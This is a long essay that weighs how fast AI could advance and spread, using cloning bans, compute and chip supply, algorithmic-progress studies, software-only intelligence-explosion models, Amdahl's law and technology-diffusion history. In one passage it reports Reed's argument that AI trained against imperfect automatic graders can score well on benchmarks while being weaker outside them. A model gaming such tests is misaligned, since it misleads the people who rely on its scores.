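Karpf mainly disputes the idea that science advances when a lone genius breaks the rules and everyone else has to adapt. He argues that research needs laboratories, money and colleagues who check each other's work, so it advances where society provides them. Governments can therefore influence which technologies appear. The journalist Garrison Lovely also uses cloning to argue that people can decline a supposedly inevitable technology. His forthcoming book is about how to stop the AI industry's race to replace people. In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes global limits on how capable AI systems may become.

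Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018) takes the opposite view, that a useful technology is likely to arrive as long as one society accepts it. The absence of human cloning is weak evidence against this, because a human clone isn't very useful to anyone. AI is plainly useful. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* puts investment in it at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and armed forces want it too. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A country may fear losing a war if it gives up advanced AI, but it loses almost nothing to its rivals by giving up human cloning.

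AI also lacks the features that made cloning repellent. A failed training run wastes money and electricity but usually harms no patient, so developers can fail thousands of times without causing a scandal. A ban would be harder to maintain for AI than for cloning, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it in hours. A single leaked model could therefore defeat the ban, whereas a ban on cloning can survive an occasional violation because every further clone would still need an egg and a surrogate mother.

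These are good reasons to think that AI will be harder to stop than cloning was, but limits on training the most advanced AI models may be easier to enforce than a ban on cloning. A cloner needs a microscope, some fine instruments and a few skilled people, and could work unnoticed in a fertility clinic. Only a few firms can train the most advanced models, and they do it in enormous data centres that inspectors could easily find.

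That advantage will shrink as methods improve. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling 2.8-fold a year, as it did for language models up to 2023, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 600 in five years, which would be much easier to hide. AI companies are also rich and politically powerful, and cloning never had a comparable industry to defend it. Cloning shows that a technology isn't inevitable just because it looks feasible and a few people want it, but it offers little evidence that governments could hold back one that powerful companies and armies want.

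### Speed and permission

Hardly anyone tried to clone a human, so we can learn little from the lack of a clone about how fast the technology could have advanced. Animal cloning is a better guide, because researchers were free to do it and had reasons to. They took more than twenty years to get from cloning a sheep to cloning a monkey, and most cloned embryos still die. Kurzweil was therefore wrong about the biology as well as the ethics. He expected in 2001 that animal methods would work well in humans, but at that time nobody had cloned a monkey from an adult cell.

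AI developers don't face this delay, because they don't have to wait for a pregnancy. The gap between early results and healthy births may be more relevant to AI. Cloning researchers greatly improved the early stage, which they could test in a week, but made less progress on healthy births. AI developers could make the same mistake if they rely on tests that a computer can score.

Forecasters also need to estimate the chance of a ban separately from the difficulty of the engineering. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being technically achievable by a certain date, and an independent 20% chance of having been stopped by governments by then. Its chance of arriving by that date is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. In 2001 Kurzweil treated the risk of a ban on cloning as close to zero.

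## Does the physical world hold AI back?

AI developers have to wait for chips and power, though not for a pregnancy as cloning researchers do. People who reply that AI is "just software" leave out this wait. Physical limits also apply when AI systems work on fusion reactors or medicines, because somebody still has to build the reactor or treat the patient.

### Chips, memory and power

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compiles published estimates of how fast AI's inputs are growing. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although data since 2024 are scarce. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Spending has risen more slowly than training compute because newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training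 the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a training cost of $100 million would rise to $8 billion in five years.

Most of a developer's research compute doesn't go into training finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a public product. Small tests are quick to start, but a leading company runs so many tests, some of them very large, that they take up most of its research chips.

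New chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. If another factory takes as long, one announced in late 2026 won't reach volume production until about 2031. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory that only three companies make in quantity. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that customers had already bought everything it would produce in 2026.

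Data centres can go up much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to turn an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips. It brought in its own gas turbines because it couldn't get enough power from the grid that quickly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

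These delays last a few years, while ITER's partners have been building one machine for two decades. Chip supply has also kept growing through all of the delays. A more serious worry is what would happen to AI if that growth slowed.

### Better methods may need more compute

Slower growth in compute would matter less if developers could keep finding better methods. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small language models with one modern improvement removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same score.

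Most of the improvements were minor, and few halved the compute needed. All the tested changes together made training about 8 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 22 times. Gundlach and colleagues then added other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data. The total was still under 100 times, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gains appear only in large models. Until 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one word at a time. The transformer, which processes a whole passage at once, then replaced them, and today's large language models are built on it. Gundlach's team trained both kinds at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times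 as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early style of transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

A second change also mattered more for large models. Developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting this had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Improvements that help models of every size contributed a further factor of 2.6. Combining these with the first change, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it, measured logarithmically.

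The extrapolation is very long, from models with at most 29 million parameters to the leading models of 2023, which had hundreds of billions, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by varying the difference in slope by 25% either way, and the two changes still made up most of the gain. They also admit that LSTMs might scale better if tuned more carefully. Their study stops at 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on training models to reason through problems step by step.

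If they are right, the "rate of algorithmic progress" depends on what a model is compared with. If a developer kept the same modern transformer design for years and only trained it with more compute, its methods would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as models get larger, but they wouldn't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

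A shortage of compute would then deprive developers of the gains that appear only at larger scale. It would also make new methods of this sort harder to discover, because they look unimpressive in small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports the second point. It reviews past inventions and finds that the biggest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer doesn't fit that view well, though, because its inventors trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

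Cunningham and colleagues also object that researchers may have found methods that suit big models because their budgets kept growing. With a fixed budget, they would have had more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

The figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper allow a rough estimate of what a halt in compute growth would cost. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (the number e). If better methods count the same as more compute, then

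yearly rise in the index = 6.5 × ln(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, the formula gives a rise of 17 points a year, not far above the 14 that Epoch has measured. If compute stops growing but methods keep improving at the same rate, the index rises by 7 points a year. If methods also slow to 1.5-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues find for small models, it rises by less than 3. So if compute stopped growing, AI progress would continue at less than half its previous pace, unless AI systems could make up the loss by doing the research themselves.

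### Can AI improve itself on the chips it already has?

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the British research organisation Forethought, considers a software-only feedback loop in which AI systems do all the work of AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the loop speeds up only if the AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Eth and Davidson read the available evidence as suggesting that the AI researchers could improve fast enough.

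Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. AI researchers can't work out which training method is best by thought alone, so they have to run experiments, which take compute. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips than it has now, the researchers would wait a long time to run their experiments.

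The dispute turns on how far extra thinking can stand in for extra experiments. Both sides use a formula that economists developed for factories:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed at which AI software improves, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of research effort, from people or AI. All three equal 1 today. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily compute and research effort can replace each other. When ρ is negative, each input limits how far the other can raise Y.

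To see why, keep compute at 1 and let research effort grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and leaves

maximum Y = (½)^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.2, the maximum speedup is 2^5, or 32. A company's software would never improve more than 32 times as fast as it does today, no matter how many AI researchers the company added or how clever they were. The table shows the results for other values, all with compute fixed.

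| ρ | 10 times the effort | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Erdil and Barnett have no estimate of ρ for AI research, so they use −0.4, the value implied by a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. With that value, progress could never reach six times today's speed, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder to find.

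Tom Davidson answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that economists estimate ρ from workplaces where the ratio of workers to machines varies by a factor of about two, and that nobody has tested the formula over the factors of thousands or millions that matter here. The estimates also describe adding more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

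Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and that compute is only a means of running them. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Both inputs in the formula would then grow.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and better algorithms don't create more of those. Davidson answers that for ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer near-full-size experiments, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This argument would be strong if researchers could measure algorithmic progress separately from compute. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of the apparently steady progress in methods came from growth in compute, so the record may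 not show that algorithms kept improving at the same rate while near-full-size experiments became scarcer.

His own guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would hardly matter in the early stages. The table only partly supports this. With ten times the effort, the choice of ρ makes little difference, but with a thousand times the effort, progress is already three times as fast at 0 as at −0.2. Davidson puts the chance of a very rapid software-only feedback loop at 10 to 40%, by which he means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. (Effective compute counts improvements in methods as if they were extra chips.)

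It is hard to say much more without better data. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both sides of the debate rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, have tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute in AI companies, but their results were inconclusive. As a cheap first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

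### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for ρ. They ask how much more productive AI research becomes with each small improvement in the AI, and whether that is enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

return to research × boost from better AI × effect of better methods on AI > 1

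The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this term is set at 1. The last term is the 6.5 points on the Epoch index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured the middle term properly, but it can be roughly estimated. Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff said in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Meeting the 15% threshold would have required about a ninefold gain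 over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. This fits METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still adds some speed. If the loop has 9/15, or 0.6, of the strength it needs, a 1% improvement in methods leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Above the self-sustaining threshold, each improvement would be bigger than the one before.

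The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole process of making a model. Using tenfold instead of threefold in the first term, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which AI has already passed. But they also think the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and research output rises by less than the speedup in human tasks, because people are only one of the inputs. Their calculation suggests that the loop is near the threshold, but there is no good way yet to tell on which side.

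They also expect the boost to grow as models improve, and there are signs that it has. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic tested whether its models made better research decisions than its staff, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

But AI may run out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first gains cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. People cost more at first, about $2,500 for each 1% gain, but kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

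An acceleration could also be temporary if AI helps with only part of the work. If a training run has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by about half. Further progress on that stage then saves almost nothing. The same limit applies to physical projects.

### When thinking isn't the slow part

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to transform science, but in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he lists five things that intelligence can't simply overcome:

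- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until the previous one has finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but only expensive accelerators can tell them which is right.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a superb intelligence couldn't predict them far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trial rules and habits slow many projects that are technically possible.
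- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thinks most of these limits will loosen with time, because an intelligent system can invent a quicker experiment or persuade people to change a rule. He guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl inspired in the 1960s shows what such a guess requires. If a fraction p of a project's time is thinking, and AI makes that part s times as fast, then

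overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

A ten-year programme might consist of six years of thinking and four years of experiments, building work and waiting for approval. AI that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the six years to about three weeks, but the programme would still take just over four years, making it about 2.5 times as fast overall. If nine of the ten years were thinking, it would be about 9 times as fast.

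| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, making it even faster barely helps. In the 60% case, going from 100 times as fast to infinitely fast saves three weeks, while halving the time spent on experiments and waiting saves two years. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is possible only if either biologists already spend at least 90% of their projects' time thinking, which seems unlikely, or AI also makes experiments shorter or fewer, which he expects.

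The formula assumes that the need for experiments stays fixed, as Davidson's critics do for AI research. If thinking takes half of the time, the formula is the same as the production function with ρ at −1, the most pessimistic row in the earlier table. Other values of ρ allow thinking to replace some of the experiments. The two disputes are therefore closely related, but AI experiments run on chips, while many experiments in biology and engineering are limited by how fast living things grow or how long construction takes.

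### Three pictures of physical progress

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, thinks that people who agree on when AGI will arrive often disagree about what happens next. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace those fields would make each year.

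In the fast picture, AI first spends months improving itself on existing hardware until it is far beyond human ability, while physical technology hardly changes. It then develops technologies in days to months that would have taken people centuries. In the slow picture, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines have also automated the physical work of making chips and generating power. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. In the third picture, which she attributes to most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival, AI modestly speeds up research or merely keeps it from slowing down.

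Under Amdahl's formula, the fast picture of a century of progress in one year is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than 1% of the time research now takes. Testing fusion's wall materials, which are still untested against neutrons, is one example of such waiting. Unless an AI could work out from existing data how they would hold up, it would need to build and run a test machine. The slow picture seems more plausible because it allows time for such building work, though robots would have to become very good at it.

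Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It is harder to develop a nuclear weapon than an axe, and a general forecast about "sci-fi technology" ignores such differences. Epoch proposes to work through them one at a time:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself.
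2. State what the AI can do, how many copies are running, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would need, or what resources they would use.

Epoch knows of only one public example, a simple solar power system that Damon Binder designed for an economy with plenty of robot labour. He found that the system could double in size within weeks. The design is specific enough for sceptics to dispute particular points, such as whether robots could mine and refine the materials that quickly.

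It may be impossible to predict what a superintelligence would do, so Epoch suggests starting with a case that is easier to picture, a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too. If they couldn't, we would at least know which further abilities would make the difference.

Epoch also gives historical examples of people who worked out a technology on paper long before anyone built it. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space. Epoch admits that it chose successful cases. The examples also show that such a calculation is little help in predicting how long the engineering will take. A rocket didn't reach space until 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, and there is still no fusion power plant, although Lawson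 worked out the conditions for fusion in 1955. Epoch has the least evidence for its third step, the estimate of time, which is where evidence is most needed.

### Data that doesn't exist yet

A laboratory full of AI researchers could also run short of things to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most jobs give it nothing to practise on. Programming is an exception, because the internet contains a great deal of code. The internet mostly contains descriptions and advice about closing a business deal or negotiating with an armed group. Reed compares learning from these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

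Reed argues that the common answer, better algorithms that learn from fewer examples, doesn't help when there are no relevant examples at all. He also doubts that AI systems could invent their own examples, because they couldn't check whether an invented test matches reality. Even in programming, he reports, human project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on one well-known benchmark. An AI that trained against such tests for a year might score very well on them but be much less impressive outside them. On this view, companies have to use AI throughout the economy before it can become superhuman at most things.

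Reed's argument is strongest where success depends on other people. Nobody can look up how customers will react to a product that doesn't exist, and the customers may not know themselves. The argument is weaker for AI systems that keep learning after their release. Reed doubts that developers could perfect such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But people learn new jobs after a fairly ordinary upbringing, so the problems may not need to be very varied.

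*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* also argues that wide use of AI will matter more than isolated research, but for a different reason. Besides reasoning, researchers have to manage long projects and work with many kinds of information. By the time AI can do all of that, it will be able to do most other jobs too. So there may never be a long period in which AI has automated research but the rest of the economy looks the same.

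### Can simulation replace the trials?

The waiting part of Amdahl's formula also shrinks if an AI can learn in a simulation what engineers now learn from a real machine. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that an AI program had controlled the plasma in a tokamak called TCV. The program had to adjust 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second. The researchers trained it entirely in a simulator, and it worked on the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

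This worked because physicists have good equations for how magnets shape a plasma. The researchers steered the program away from conditions where the simulator was unreliable. Other parts of plasma physics are harder to simulate. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI to avoid tearing instabilities, which can suddenly end a fusion reaction, on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. That team trained its AI on records of earlier experiments on the machine. Both projects saved experimental time, but the second needed records from a tokamak that had already run for years. Nobody has such records for a plasma of ITER's size at full power.

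A more famous example from biology is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Laboratories often spent months or years working out a single shape, and AlphaFold can now predict many of them in minutes, which has made a great many experiments unnecessary. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over five decades, and few other fields have a comparable collection.

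AI can speed up the early stages of drug development, but clinical trials still take years. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung disease, which often takes several years. It chose the candidate in early 2021. A medical journal published the results of a trial in 71 patients in 2025, and the drug still needed larger and longer trials. If discovery normally takes four years of a ten-year programme, cutting it to 18 months makes the whole programme only about 1.3 times as fast.

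Amodei has a good reply to this. Clinical trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work, and it takes a lot of patients to tell a small benefit from luck. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The first COVID-19 vaccines worked very well, and regulators authorised them less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

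However, those trials were quick because many people were catching the virus. In a trial of a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, doctors have to wait years for enough people in the untreated group to become ill, however well the drug works. They could save time by measuring an early sign of the disease instead, for example with a blood test, but they would first need a long trial to show that changing the sign also prevents the illness.

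## How long do technologies take to spread, and is AI faster?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its release, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American homes. Faster adoption alone doesn't show that AI will transform the economy sooner than electricity did, because people used electric motors, telephones and computers for a long time before these made them much more productive. To judge that, we also need to know how deeply people use AI and what they get from it.

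### Two centuries of adoption lags

Economists first studied the spread of technology by counting users. In 1957 Zvi Griliches showed that the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Counting users works well for seed, because a farmer either plants hybrid corn in a field or doesn't, but badly for telephones, because a country with one phone per village and a country with one per person both count as adopters.

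In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured the amount of use instead, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity. They estimated when a technology arrived in each country from the shape of the country's usage curve. In simplified form,

log of use = level + trend × t + b × ln(t − year of invention − adoption lag)

t is the current year, so the bracket is the number of years since the technology arrived. The logarithm of that number rises steeply at first and then flattens, growing by 0.18 between the fifth year and the sixth but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. If a country's use of a technology is growing fast but that growth is slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. The "level" term reflects how intensively a country uses the technology, with less intensive use giving a lower curve. Comin and Hobijn studied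 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, though the lag varied greatly between technologies.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Range for the middle 80% of countries |
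|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 to 122 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 to 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 13 to 33 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country is about 1.1% shorter for each year later the technology was invented. At that rate, a technology from 1950 reaches countries in about a third of the time taken by one from 1850.

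These estimates are rough. The method can place a technology's arrival before its invention, which is why 4G has a negative number. Fink and colleagues accepted errors of up to ten years in that direction and still discarded 43% of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise. Some of the decline also comes from when the data end. The 4G figures stop in 2023, only 14 years after the technology's invention, so they can't include a lag of 40 years. But railways and cars both had plenty of time to reach the slowest countries, and cars still reached them much sooner after their invention.

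The lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives a lag of 37 years, although Americans were already driving electric cars in the 1890s. AI's lag is very short if we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only about two years longer if we count from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. If we count from the first trainable neural networks, in the 1950s, AI was slower to arrive than most of the technologies in the table.

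*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) finds that over two centuries, new technologies reached poor countries with less and less delay compared with rich ones, but the gap in how intensively the two groups used them grew. Fink and colleagues find the same for technologies invented before 1990. On average, poorer countries use a technology about half as intensively as rich ones (the paper gives 53% in one place and 44% in another). The gap seems to vanish for mobile networks, but those data include everyone within reach of a signal, even people who don't own a phone.

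Fusion would face the same delays after its first success. Solar power took 56 years on average to reach a country and wind power took 23, even though customers can use their electricity without changing anything, as they could with fusion. A working fusion plant in the 2030s would therefore be an early step in the technology's spread.

### Why electric factories took forty years to pay off

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though companies were buying so many computers. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) pointed out that electricity had once been just as disappointing. American manufacturers first used electric motors in 1883. By 1900, these motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*).

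Manufacturers of the time designed their factories around a steam engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if workers needed only one machine, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

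The first manufacturers to buy electric motors usually kept this arrangement and replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The owners got cheap hydroelectric power from upriver, but their employees worked much as before.

Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why that last change mattered so much. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster. Electricians could rewire one department while the others kept running.

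Most manufacturers didn't make these changes until the 1920s. Many owned steam-age factories that still worked, and replacing them wouldn't have paid. Electricity from central power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. Between 1919 and 1929, electric motors' share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose by 72% over the same decade, almost as much as the 87% rise over the previous forty years.

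Higher wages also contributed to the surge in productivity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had to get more out of each worker. David and Wright argue that higher wages and electrification reinforced each other, and that neither explains the surge alone.

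### Why AT&T took ninety years to replace its operators

A company can take decades to automate a single task. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why this took so long.

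AT&T had good reasons to hurry. A network of n telephones has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about a billion in a city with 45,000 telephones. Operators found it increasingly hard to connect calls quickly, and the company worried about running out of suitable young women to hire. It also had plenty of money and made its own equipment.

But besides plugging in wires, operators looked up numbers, handled emergencies, timed calls and wrote the tickets AT&T used to prepare bills. To replace them, AT&T had to find another way to do each of these jobs. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire or rebuild its exchanges, get regulators' approval to change its prices, and teach millions of customers to dial. Callers had been asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers on the dial.

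Once AT&T knew how to switch to dial service, cost became the main obstacle. The machines saved a lot of money in big cities but very little in small towns. Dial service covered 32% of the network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. It reached the smallest exchanges only as the equipment improved and the towns grew.

Some technologies need less reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers could plant hybrid corn, and doctors could give vaccines, without changing much else, and both spread quickly. They cite a similar distinction in AI, where a bank can add a fraud-detection program to its existing checks, but a retailer that wants to send goods before customers order them needs a completely different system for delivery and returns. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (2024) recommends checking what else a business would have to change before predicting how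 fast it will adopt AI.

New technologies may be taking less time to raise productivity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites research showing that steam power did little for British productivity before 1830, more than a century after the first practical steam engines. Computers had larger effects sooner. Kishtainy expects AI to follow the faster pattern of computers, but still to require new ways of organising work.

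### How many people use AI

Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with household technologies such as electricity and the microwave oven. Among those that eventually reached 70% of American homes, the time needed fell from about 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. The second column of this table comes from extending that trend to 2022.

| Share of the US population | Time predicted from past technologies | Time ChatGPT took |
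|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 8 years | Just under 2 years |
| 30% | 10.5 years | About 2.5 years |

The comparison isn't exact, because the older figures count households while ChatGPT's count people who use it at least weekly. This probably makes ChatGPT look slower than it was, since a household counts if just one person in it uses the technology. On the other hand, Epoch kept only technologies that had reached 70% of homes, and nobody knew in 2022 whether ChatGPT would reach that level.

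ChatGPT grew from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025, according to Epoch, while the share of users who paid fell from 5.5% to 4%. OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

The best evidence on AI use at work comes from *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of workers in the United States and six European countries. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, up 3.6 percentage points from mid-2025. The European figures ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. Office computers spread more slowly. Census figures show that 25% of employed American adults used a computer at work in 1984 and 50% in 1997.

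American workers spent only 5.2% of all working hours using AI. Since 43% of them used it, the average user spent about 12% of their working hours with it, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. The share of hours is rising, since the estimate for August 2024 was between 0.5% and 3.5%.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses about AI. Until November 2025, it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which could leave out a company that used AI only for marketing or accounts. It then began asking about use in any business function. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025 on the old question, and was 17.3% on the new one. A chart that joined the two series would show a jump from 10%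 to 17.3% in two months, mostly because the wording changed.

On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That is close to what businesses predicted in November 2025, which was a rise of about four points over the next six months.

Other surveys give very different figures. Bick and colleagues estimate that 34% of American firms would have counted as AI users in early 2025 if the Census Bureau had asked about a list of specific technologies, as European statisticians do. They also cite a survey of senior executives that puts the share at 78%. Those executives worked disproportionately for large companies, and they answered questions about their own use of AI first, which may have affected their answers about their companies.

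| What researchers measured | Result | Date |
|---|---:|---|
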